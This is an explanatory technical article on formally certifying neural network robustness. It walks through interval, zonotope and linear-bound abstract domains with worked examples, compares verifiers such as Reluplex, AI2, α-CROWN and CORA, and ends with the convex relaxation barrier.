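# Certifying neural network robustness with abstract interpretation: stronger attacks, and the trade-off between completeness, performance and soundness

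## What it means to certify that a network is robust

Robustness certification mathematically proves that a trained neural network keeps giving the same correct answer when its input changes slightly. A certificate covers every input in a set, usually an infinite one, whereas a test checks one input at a time. The methods come mostly from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Many of them use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for analysing ordinary software. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, call it the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks efficiently, though they have built several of the tools themselves.

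### Adversarial examples and the limits of testing

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network misclassifies, even though it classified the original correctly. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify the light as green. They concede that the example is arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) alter an image of a handwritten 0 using the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that adds a small multiple of a computed noise pattern to the pixels. An undefended network classifies the altered image as a 9.

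One such image proves that the network is not robust, but failing to find one proves very little. Gehr and colleagues calculate that an attacker who may brighten any of 84 nearly white pixels in an image of a handwritten 8 can produce more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images, if pixel intensities are stored as 64-bit numbers. A million random tests without a failure would be decent evidence that failures are rare among random images, but an attacker deliberately searches for those rare failures.

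*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in aviation. Engineers had tested a collision-avoidance system for aircraft in 1.5 million simulated encounters, and wanted to replace its lookup table with neural networks. Katz and colleagues judged that many simulations insufficient for a network, because it is a continuous function and a faulty region can lie between the simulated points.

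### What a network computes

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins with a network that takes one number x and computes max(0, 2x + 1). The part 2x + 1 is affine, meaning it multiplies the input by a constant (the weight) and adds another (the bias). The part max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. For x = 3, the network outputs 7. For x = −2, the affine part gives −3, so the output is 0.

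Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies the ReLU to every component, so it computes max(0, Wx + b). For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the input to the first layer is a vector of 784 numbers. Training sets the weights and biases. Convolutional layers, the usual choice for images, do the same with a matrix whose rows reuse the same few weights. The final layer gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

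A network with two inputs is enough to show how the proofs work. Its one hidden layer comes from a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Let h₁ be the score for class A and h₂ the score for class B. The input (1, 0.3) gives h₁ = 1.3 and h₂ = 0.7, so the network classifies it as A.

The ReLU is the only step that is not affine. If we know which ReLUs are active (have a positive input) and which are inactive (have a negative input), the whole network is a single affine function. When both ReLUs in the small network are active, h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, so the network chooses class A exactly when x₂ is positive. Real networks are harder to analyze because a set of inputs usually contains some for which a given ReLU is active and others for which it is inactive.

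### The robustness property

Certifying that a network is robust means proving that small changes to an input whose correct class is known don't change the network's answer. Ideally, we would prove the stronger property that the network classifies every image correctly. But as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can write that property down, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. That is also why people train networks for the task.

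"Small changes" needs a definition. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may change and by how much, and the perturbation set contains every input that the threat model lets the attacker reach from a given starting point. In the standard case the attacker may change every component of the input, each by at most ε. The resulting set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

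Despite its name it has the shape of a box. A network f is locally robust at x, with correct class y, if

class(f(x′)) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε).

The small network is locally robust at (1, 0.3) for every ε below 0.3, since x₂ then stays positive, but not for any ε above 0.3. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this threshold the maximal safe radius.

Other threat models, such as rotating an image or rewording a sentence, give other sets. In the brightening attack of Gehr and colleagues, only pixels with an intensity of at least 1 − δ can change, and their intensity can only increase, up to 1. With δ = 0.2, an image of three pixels with intensities 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9 keeps its first pixel fixed, while the second can take any value from 0.85 to 1 and the third any value from 0.9 to 1.

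A robustness certificate covers only the set of perturbations used in its proof. Gehr and colleagues proved that the fast gradient sign method cannot turn a particular handwritten 0 into an adversarial example for a specially trained network, at any strength from 0 to 0.3. The perturbation set in that proof is a line segment, because the attack moves the image in one fixed direction. The proof does not cover an attack that changes each pixel by just as much but moves the image in another direction.

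Local robustness is also a weak property in other ways. A certificate for one photograph guarantees nothing about a different photograph. A network that assigns every image to the same class is perfectly robust, as Singh and colleagues note, so robustness figures mean little without accuracy figures. A global version would cover all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues tried to prove one by encoding two copies of a network side by side and comparing their outputs, but succeeded only for small networks.

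### Sound, complete and precise

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three verdicts. "Holds" means it has found a proof. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, a concrete input in the perturbation set for which the property fails. "Unknown" means it has found neither. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick check for "holds", so a user has to trust the method that produced that verdict.

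| Quality of the verifier | What it rules out | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "Holds" for a property that is false | "Unknown" for a property that is true |
| Complete | "Unknown" as the final verdict, given enough time | A running time longer than anyone can wait |
| Precise (a matter of degree) | Many of the "unknown" verdicts that loose bounds cause | "Unknown" where the bounds are still too loose |

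Precision measures how closely the computed bounds fit the values that the network can take. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that always prints "unknown" is sound, and one that always prints "holds" is complete. Combining them is hard, as is doing so fast enough for networks that people use.

### Computing with formulas

Symbolic inference manipulates a formula that describes a set of inputs, because a program can't check infinitely many inputs one by one. For example, the inequality 0.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.1 describes infinitely many values, and doubling each part gives 1.8 ≤ 2x₁ ≤ 2.2 without trying any of them.

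If the final formula is exact, it describes the possible results and nothing else. The PSI solver, presented in *Exact Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, works this way. Timon Gehr built it with Sasa Misailovic and Martin Vechev before *AI2*, on which he is first author. PSI takes a probabilistic program, which draws some of its values at random, and computes the exact probability density of the result. If the program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1, PSI represents the density by a formula that equals 1 inside that range and 0 outside it, then updates the formula for each remaining line of the program. Almost all other tools for such programs approximate the density, for instance by sampling.

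Exact inference is possible for a ReLU network too, since the network is a program without loops, but the number of cases is an obstacle. Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative splits the formula into two cases, so n such ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

Verifiers for large networks therefore use an over-approximation, a simpler formula that covers every value the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If this larger set contains no wrong classification, neither does the true set. If it does contain one, the verdict is "unknown", because no real input may produce that value. Sampling can miss values that the network does produce, so it cannot support a proof.

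### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is the general theory of over-approximations of this kind. It works with abstract elements, which are formulas from some fixed family, for example one interval per neuron. Write γ(a) for the set of concrete values that the abstract element a stands for. For each operation f in the network, the designer of the verifier supplies an abstract transformer f#, which turns one abstract element into another. The transformer is sound if, for every a,

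f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

The left side is the set of outputs from running f on every value in γ(a), which nobody can do when γ(a) is infinite. The right side comes from a single calculation on the formula. The condition requires the right side to contain every output in the left side. For a ReLU and an interval [l, u], the transformer returns [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This is sound because increasing a ReLU's input never decreases its output.

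For the small network at (1, 0.3) with ε = 0.1, the inputs lie in [0.9, 1.1] and [0.2, 0.4], so x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.1, 1.5] and x₁ − x₂ in [0.5, 0.9]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The score for A is at least 1.1 and the score for B is at most 0.9, which proves robustness for the whole infinite set of inputs.

With ε = 0.2, the same calculation puts h₁ in [0.9, 1.7] and h₂ in [0.3, 1.1]. These intervals overlap, so the verdict is "unknown", although the network is robust up to 0.3. The lowest value of h₁ needs x₁ = 0.8 and the highest value of h₂ needs x₁ = 1.2, so no single input can produce both. Separate intervals do not record that the two neurons share an input. With ε = 0.4, the property is false, and the input (1, −0.1) is a counterexample, with scores of 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B.

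A proof about a deep network needs one more fact, that sound steps chain together. Suppose the network applies f and then g, and both transformers are sound. Soundness of f# gives

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)).

Applying g to every member of both sets preserves the inclusion, and soundness of g# then extends it:

g(f(γ(a))) ⊆ g(γ(f#(a))) ⊆ γ(g#(f#(a))).

The same step works for any number of layers, so a designer can prove each transformer sound separately and reuse it in any network. If the first abstract element covers the perturbation set and the last one contains only outputs with the correct class, the network is robust.

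Precision does not carry over from step to step in this way. Singh and colleagues point out that combining the best possible transformers for two operations may not give the best transformer for the pair. In the example with ε = 0.2, each neuron's interval is as tight as possible, and precision is lost only when the two scores are compared. The intervals give h₁ − h₂ a range of [−0.2, 1.4], while its true range is [0.2, 1]. Richer families of formulas, such as zonotopes, lose less precision because they keep some of the relationships between neurons.

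### Reluplex and AI2

In the early 2010s, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella could verify networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, raised the limit to hundreds with an exact method that searches for a counterexample to the property being verified. Without the ReLUs, the search would be a system of linear inequalities, which the simplex algorithm solves efficiently. Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for the value before it and one for the value after. It temporarily allows the two values to be inconsistent and repairs the pairs one at a time. The program splits the problem into an active case and an inactive one only when the same pair has needed five repairs. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

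Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 prototype networks for the collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, among other things, that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Proving robustness around one input took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) continues this line of work with a verification framework for convolutional networks.

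In 2018, AI2 became the first verifier to apply abstract interpretation to neural networks at scale. Gehr and colleagues used it to prove robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, a type of network that no earlier sound tool could handle. On fully connected networks with 1,200 neurons or more, AI2 took a few minutes, while Reluplex took hours. This comparison somewhat overstates AI2's advantage, because Reluplex will eventually determine whether a property holds, but a property that AI2 fails to prove may be true or false.

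A complete verifier has to consider both cases of every ReLU that its bounds leave undecided, and in the worst case each one doubles the work. Merging the cases into one looser formula saves time, but the verifier then answers "unknown" for some properties that are true. Computing less precisely also saves time, but it can make the verifier unsound. The Reluplex procedure is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than the rounded floating-point arithmetic of ordinary processors. Katz and colleagues used floating point and added checks on the accumulated rounding error, but acknowledged that the checks do not guarantee soundness.

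## How abstract domains bound a network's outputs

A family of formulas and its transformers together make up an abstract domain. Most current verifiers build on intervals, zonotopes or linear bounds. A network with two inputs is enough to compare them. Let x₁ and x₂ each take any value in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

r₁ = ReLU(h₁), r₂ = ReLU(h₂)

y = r₁ + r₂

The true range of y is [0, 2]. A sum of ReLUs cannot be negative. If both ReLUs are active, y = h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y equals that neuron's input, which is also at most 2. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5, which holds with a margin of 0.5. The proof is hard because both neurons are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative.

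### Intervals

The interval domain keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. In an affine layer z = Wx + b, a positive weight carries the lower bound of x into the lower bound of z, while a negative weight swaps the two ends. If W⁺ holds the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, then

lower bound of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

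The ReLU transformer, as before, applies the ReLU to both ends. On the example, this gives

h₁ ∈ [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2]

h₂ ∈ [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2]

r₁ ∈ [0, 2], r₂ ∈ [0, 2]

y ∈ [0 + 0, 2 + 2] = [0, 4]

The upper bound of 4 is above 2.5, so the verdict is "unknown". An output of 4 would need both h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2, but the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second requires x₂ = −1.

This analysis, interval bound propagation (IBP), requires the least computation of all. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has mn weights, and IBP multiplies by each weight twice, so bounding the outputs for an infinite set of inputs takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs.

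### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron by a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. In a worked example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), an input that ranges over [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁. Two neurons that depend on the same input contain the same symbol, and the shared symbol shows that they are related. For a whole layer, a vector c of centres and a matrix G of coefficients represent all vectors c + Ge, where e is the vector of noise symbols.

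The affine transformer replaces c by Wc + b and G by WG. This step is exact. Here x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, so

h₁ = e₁ + e₂

h₂ = e₁ − e₂

Adding the two gives 2e₁, with the correct range of [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic would give [−4, 4] for the same sum.

To find the range of a single neuron, a verifier adds the absolute values of its coefficients to the centre and subtracts them from it. If the resulting interval [l, u] lies entirely above 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it lies entirely below, the output is 0. For an unstable neuron, the DeepZ transformer (2018) draws a sloping strip around the graph of the ReLU. The slope is

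λ = u / (u − l)

On [l, u], the difference ReLU(h) − λh is smallest at h = 0, where it is 0, and largest at both ends, where it is −ul/(u − l). Half of that maximum is

μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

so the transformer returns

r = λh + μ + μe′

where e′ is a fresh noise symbol. With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ equal 0.5, and the example continues:

r₁ = 0.5(e₁ + e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₃

r₂ = 0.5(e₁ − e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₄

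y = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄

y ∈ [1 − 2, 1 + 2] = [−1, 3]

The symbol e₂ cancels, which lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3, still too high to prove the property. The lower bound is worse than the interval bound because the strip includes negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. Intersecting the two results would give [0, 3].

If q is the number of noise symbols, the product WG takes mnq multiplications. Each unstable neuron adds a symbol, so q grows from layer to layer. The extra computation can make the bounds much tighter, though how much depends on the network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares intervals ("boxes") with zonotopes on models that read a text one token at a time. On one Mamba model, the median radius certified with zonotopes was 110 times the box radius for a change one token away, and 30 times for a change 512 tokens away. On a simpler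 S4D model, the factors were 10 and 1.1. A zonotope bound at distance 512 took as much computation as 34 to 110 box evaluations, which is hard to justify for the 10% gain on the S4D model.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

Two groups published nearly the same third domain, one as CROWN in 2018 and the other as DeepPoly in 2019. It derives from the polyhedron domain, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced in 1978 for ordinary programs. An element of the polyhedron domain is any set of linear inequalities. As Albarghouthi explains, DeepPoly limits the number of inequalities to keep the element small. According to Singh and colleagues, the unrestricted domain suits networks poorly because a network has far more nonlinear steps than a typical program and usually no loops.

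Each neuron gets one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, written in terms of neurons in an earlier layer. For an affine neuron, both bounds are the weighted sum itself, so nothing is lost. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], the upper bound is the straight line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower bound is a line through the origin:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

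DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. In the example the two areas are equal, and choosing α = 0 gives

0 ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ 0.5h + 1

Back-substitution then works from the output towards the input. At each step, the verifier replaces every neuron in the current expression with its own bound:

y = r₁ + r₂

≤ (0.5h₁ + 1) + (0.5h₂ + 1)

= 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2

= x₁ + 2

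≤ 3

For the lower bound, y ≥ 0 + 0 = 0. The result is [0, 3], and "y is at most 2.5" remains unproved.

The bound improves only if the verifier substitutes all the way back to the inputs. If it stopped at 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2 and inserted the intervals for h₁ and h₂, it would get 4 again, because x₂ cancels only in the next line. The sign of each coefficient determines which bound the verifier substitutes. To bound r₁ − r₂ from above, it must replace r₁ with its upper bound and r₂ with its lower bound, which gives 0.5h₁ + 1 − 0. This is at most 2.

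A program does the substitutions for a whole layer at once. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) writes them as a chain of matrix products, one for each layer on the way back. The verifier needs l and u for every ReLU before it can draw that ReLU's lines, so it starts a new chain at every layer, and later layers have longer chains.

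The table gives the counts for the tenth layer of a fully connected network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in each layer. They follow from the matrix sizes.

| Domain | Bounds on y in the example | Multiplications for the tenth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | 2 million |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | 1 billion if no neuron is unstable, 10 billion if all are |
| Linear bounds | [0, 3] | 18 billion (nine matrix products each for the lower and upper bounds) |

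Convolutional layers need fewer, because most entries of their matrices are zero, and graphics processors (GPUs) can do these products in parallel.

### Where precision is lost

The graph of a ReLU is a bent line with no area. Every domain replaces it with a region, and for an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], the areas are

intervals: u(u − l)

zonotopes: −ul

DeepPoly: half of (u − l) times the smaller of u and −l

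In the example, these are 8, 4 and 4. For a less symmetric neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, they are 12, 3 and 2, so choosing the lower line's slope independently of the upper line's helps more.

In the example, the added area raises the upper bound on y to 3, although the true maximum is 2. The upper line 0.5h + 1 is exact at h = −2 and h = 2, but too high by 1 at h = 0 and by 0.5 at h = 1. On the edge of the input region where x₁ = 1, y is always 2. At x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1, and each upper bound is 0.5 too high. At x₂ = 1, the neurons receive 2 and 0, so the first bound is exact and the second is 1 too high. The two errors add up to 1 everywhere on this edge, which accounts for the whole difference between the bound and the true maximum.

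*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into two parts. Geometric loss comes from replacing the true set of ReLU inputs with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from restricting the linear bounds drawn over that set. The paper shows that if the simpler set is a box, the lines above, with α free to vary, cause no functional loss. In the example, the box is −2 ≤ h₁, h₂ ≤ 2, and y would reach 4 at its corner (2, 2), but no input produces that corner. The pairs (h₁, h₂) that the network can produce form a diamond, |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2, with half the area of the box. Back-substitution recovers part of the difference when it cancels x₂, but the lines still have to hold for the whole box. Tighter lines require joint constraints on several neurons.

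A verifier can lose relations between inputs before the first layer if the description of the input set omits them. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the worst error of a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. The channel can rotate the signal's phase by a small unknown angle, which is the same for every symbol in the transmission. Separate intervals for the symbols allow each one to rotate by a different angle. Encoding the shared rotation with two numbers reduced the largest decoder's median certified error from 0.46 to 0.27 for the same network and channel.

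Depth makes both kinds of loss worse. If an interval at one layer is too wide, it can cross zero when the true range doesn't, and the verifier then has to treat a stable neuron as unstable. Relaxing that neuron adds more area, which widens the intervals at the next layer.

### Optimised slopes

DeepPoly chooses α by comparing areas, but the smallest area at one neuron does not always give the best bound on the output. α-CROWN (2021) tunes the slopes for the property being verified. In Le and colleagues' version, the verifier first computes rough intervals with IBP and gives each unstable neuron a starting slope. It then back-substitutes from every layer, calculates how the final bound would change if each slope changed slightly, and moves all the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound. It resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end, and repeats the process a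 fixed number of times. Every slope in that range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after any round and the bound still holds.

The example needs a different property to show the benefit. Suppose the goal is to prove that y is never less than x₁, which is true. Inserting the lower lines gives

y − x₁ ≥ α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ − x₁ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂

The right side is −x₁ if both slopes are 0, x₁ if both are 1, and x₂ or −x₂ if one is 0 and the other is 1. Its minimum is −1 in every case, so all four of DeepPoly's possible choices fail to prove the property. Raising both slopes from 0 to 0.25 improves the bound to −0.5. At 0.5, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are both 0, so the bound is 0, which proves the property.

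α-CROWN does not improve the bound for the original property, because the expression x₁ + 2 contains no α. Its derivation used only the upper lines, which are fixed once l and u are known. In deeper networks, the slopes can still affect an upper bound indirectly, because back-substitution uses lower lines wherever a coefficient is negative, and tighter intervals in early layers produce better upper lines later.

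Each round of tuning requires a full set of backward passes. Le and colleagues rate α-CROWN's bounds as the tightest among incomplete verifiers, but Chiu and colleagues obtain tighter ones when the attacker is limited by the total Euclidean size of the change (an ℓ2 threat model) instead of by the change to each pixel.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results that give some idea of how far these bounds go without case splitting. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It placed ninth of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, starts from the same kind of bounds and adds case splitting.

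### Changing the abstract element

Unlike slope tuning, several newer methods change the shape of the abstract element, usually by adding back some of the information that the classical domains discard.

Constrained zonotopes do this with inequalities on the noise symbols. For each unstable ReLU, the version in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) keeps DeepZ's strip and adds the constraints r ≥ 0 and r ≥ h, which cut off the parts of the strip below the graph. In the running example, this raises the lower bound of y from −1 to 0, its true value. The upper bound stays at 3 because the constraints remove nothing above the graph. The analysis also takes more computation, because adding up absolute values no longer gives a neuron's exact range. Instead, it calls a linear programming solver, which optimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.

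The constraints come from earlier work on PyRAT, a verifier that combines several zonotope domains and placed third in the 2026 competition. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) also uses linear constraints to tighten the bounds of intermediate layers, but does so during case splitting.

Chiu and colleagues replace the box. For ℓ2 attacks, the perturbation set is a ball, and the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, intersected the box with an ellipsoid whose axes had to line up with the neurons. A weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid, so the aligned one could be much too wide in some directions. The new method keeps the tilted set by storing the previous layer's set together with the affine map applied to it. In the running example, this would mean keeping the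 diamond.

Computing linear bounds over such a set exactly requires a large, slow optimisation, so Chiu and colleagues use a simpler condition that is sufficient for soundness. They also re-optimise the slopes, because slopes inherited from the box do not always give tighter bounds over the smaller set. On five image classifiers, verified accuracy was 17% to 57.5% higher than with the best earlier methods. These gains apply to networks trained without a penalty on sensitivity to input changes, since the aligned ellipsoids already worked well on networks trained with one.

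CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, extracts more information from ordinary zonotopes by working backwards from constraints on the output to constraints on the input. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses the fact that a zonotope is the projection, or shadow, of a cube whose coordinates are the noise symbols. Passing the zonotope through a layer changes the projection and may add new coordinates, but the original coordinates keep their meaning. The input and output sets are therefore shadows of the same cube, which the paper calls a shared latent space. Any constraint on the output translates into a constraint on the noise symbols, which in turn constrains the input.

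This is enough to settle the running example. The zonotope for the output was

y = e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄

where e₁ is x₁ itself. The last two terms add at most 1, so y can exceed 2.5 only if x₁ exceeds 0.5. All inputs with a smaller x₁ are already safe, and the verifier can discard them. It then repeats the analysis with x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ still in [−1, 1]:

h₁ ∈ [−0.5, 2], h₂ ∈ [−0.5, 2]

λ = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, μ = 1 / 5 = 0.2

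y = 0.8(h₁ + h₂) + 0.4 + 0.2e₃ + 0.2e₄

= 1.6x₁ + 0.4 + 0.2e₃ + 0.2e₄

≤ 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4

The second pass, still using DeepZ's domain, proves that the property holds because the smaller input set reduces the area of the approximation around each ReLU. A harder problem may need many such passes, or the refinement may stall, so CORA combines refinement with splitting.

The same link between output and input can guide the search for counterexamples. The zonotope's highest value, 3, occurs at e₁ = 1 for any value of e₂, so the input (1, 0) is a natural candidate. The network's output there is 2, so this input is not a counterexample.

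Koller and colleagues measured the effect of the refinement by comparing versions with and without it. They used the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex experiments and a benchmark of sentence classifiers, and averaged the results over the problems that both versions solved.

| | Collision avoidance, without → with | Sentence classification, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 → 652 | 4,402 → 1,529 |
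| Longest time per problem | 32.5 s → 15.1 s | 19.9 s → 12.4 s |
| Longest time per iteration | 119 ms → 303 ms | 54 ms → 89 ms |
| Share of all problems solved | 99.5% → 99.5% | 80.8% → 89.2% |

The number of subproblems fell by about 60% and 65%, while each iteration became slower. On the sentence classifiers, the search found 647 counterexamples within 50 iterations, compared with 257 for the fast gradient sign method.

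CORA still did not outperform linear bounds. α,β-CROWN had solved every problem in both benchmarks at the 2024 competition, though on a more powerful GPU than the laptop GPU that Koller and colleagues used. In the 2026 competition, CORA placed sixth, partly because it entered only 19 of the 30 benchmarks and a tool earns no points on a benchmark it skips. α,β-CROWN entered all 30.

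## What convex bounds cannot prove

In the two-neuron example, zonotopes and linear bounds both gave y ≤ 3, although the true maximum of y = r₁ + r₂ is 2. A tighter convex region around each ReLU would not have helped, because 3 is the lowest upper bound that any method can give if it encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region.

### The triangle relaxation

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], the convex hull of the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u):

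r ≥ 0

r ≥ h

r ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

Rüdiger Ehlers proposed this triangle relaxation in 2017. DeepPoly uses the same upper line but only one of the two lower lines. Keeping both reduces the area to −ul/2, which is 2 in the example, compared with 4 for DeepPoly. Back-substitution can use only one lower line at a time. To use both, a verifier passes all the inequalities to a linear programming solver.

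Every convex region that contains the graph also contains the triangle. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive 1, and r₁ = r₂ = 1.5 satisfies every inequality, so the triangles still allow y = 3.

The triangles leave out the diamond constraint |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2, which prevents h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ from both being large. Since ReLU(h) = 0.5h + 0.5|h|,

r₁ + r₂ = 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5(|h₁| + |h₂|)

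≤ 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 1

= x₁ + 1

≤ 2

This is the exact bound. Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 2, so the joint constraint is lower by 1 everywhere.

### The barrier on trained networks

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this limit matters in practice. The paper first proved that the limit also applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, where any trial solution gives a valid bound and the solver searches for the best one. It then computed the best bound that the triangles allow, using two linear programs for each hidden neuron, to find the lowest and highest input it can receive, and one for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 years of processor time.

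In one experiment, Salman and colleagues bounded the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify. An attack gives a lower bound on this share and a verifier gives an upper bound. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps towards a misclassification while staying inside the perturbation set. They also ran an exact solver with a one-hour limit, so some of its answers are ranges. The results below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits.

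| Training method and ε | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Fast approximation of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20% | 20–49% | 66% | 76% |
| Adversarial (on attacked images), 0.1 | 16% | 16–34% | 62% | 71% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 13% | 14% | 17% | 18% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved at least 66% of the images robust, while the best triangle bound proved only 38%. The relaxation therefore accounts for at least 27 percentage points of the gap. Computing the best triangle bound took an enormous amount of computation and improved on the fast method by only 10 points. The barrier almost disappears for the network in the last row, which was trained using a verifier's bounds.

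A second experiment used ten images per dataset to find the largest radius ε that each method could certify. On MNIST, the radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one, except on networks with certified training, where the factor was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the factor was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. These factors are weaker evidence than the table, because PGD may have missed adversarial examples closer to the image.

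### Constraints on several neurons

In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced k-ReLU, a method that derives joint constraints automatically for groups of k neurons. For the pair in the example, it works as follows:

1. Bound every sum of the inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. For two neurons there are eight such bounds, including h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 and h₁ − h₂ ≤ 2. Together they describe the diamond |h₁| + |h₂| ≤ 2.
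2. Cut the diamond into four parts according to the signs of h₁ and h₂. Within each part, both ReLUs are linear, so the outputs are exact.
3. Compute the convex hull of the four parts in the space of h₁, h₂, r₁ and r₂. One of its sides is the joint constraint r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 1.

A group of k neurons has 3ᵏ − 1 input bounds and 2ᵏ parts, and computing each convex hull also takes time exponential in k in the worst case. Singh and colleagues therefore computed hulls only for groups of two or three neurons, and approximated the hull for a group of five by combining the constraints from every group of three within it.

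On a network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons, the volume of the box around the possible outputs fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so its intervals were on average about 5 times narrower with pairs than with triangles, and 8 times narrower with groups of three. The full verifier, kPoly, certified 506 of 950 images on this network, compared with 259 for DeepPoly, but took 464 seconds per image instead of 0.9. Some of the gain came from an exact encoding that kPoly also used for one layer. In a cleaner comparison on 100 images and a small convolutional network, Singh and colleagues certified 20 images with triangles and 35 with joint constraints.

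*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier without grouping neurons. It relates each ReLU's output to all the inputs of the neuron, instead of only to their weighted sum h. In the running example, x₁ is at most 1, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₂. Since 1 + x₂ is also never negative,

r₁ ≤ 1 + x₂

and, by the same argument,

r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

Adding the two gives y ≤ 2. Salman and colleagues' barrier therefore applies to methods that summarise a neuron's inputs in the single number h.

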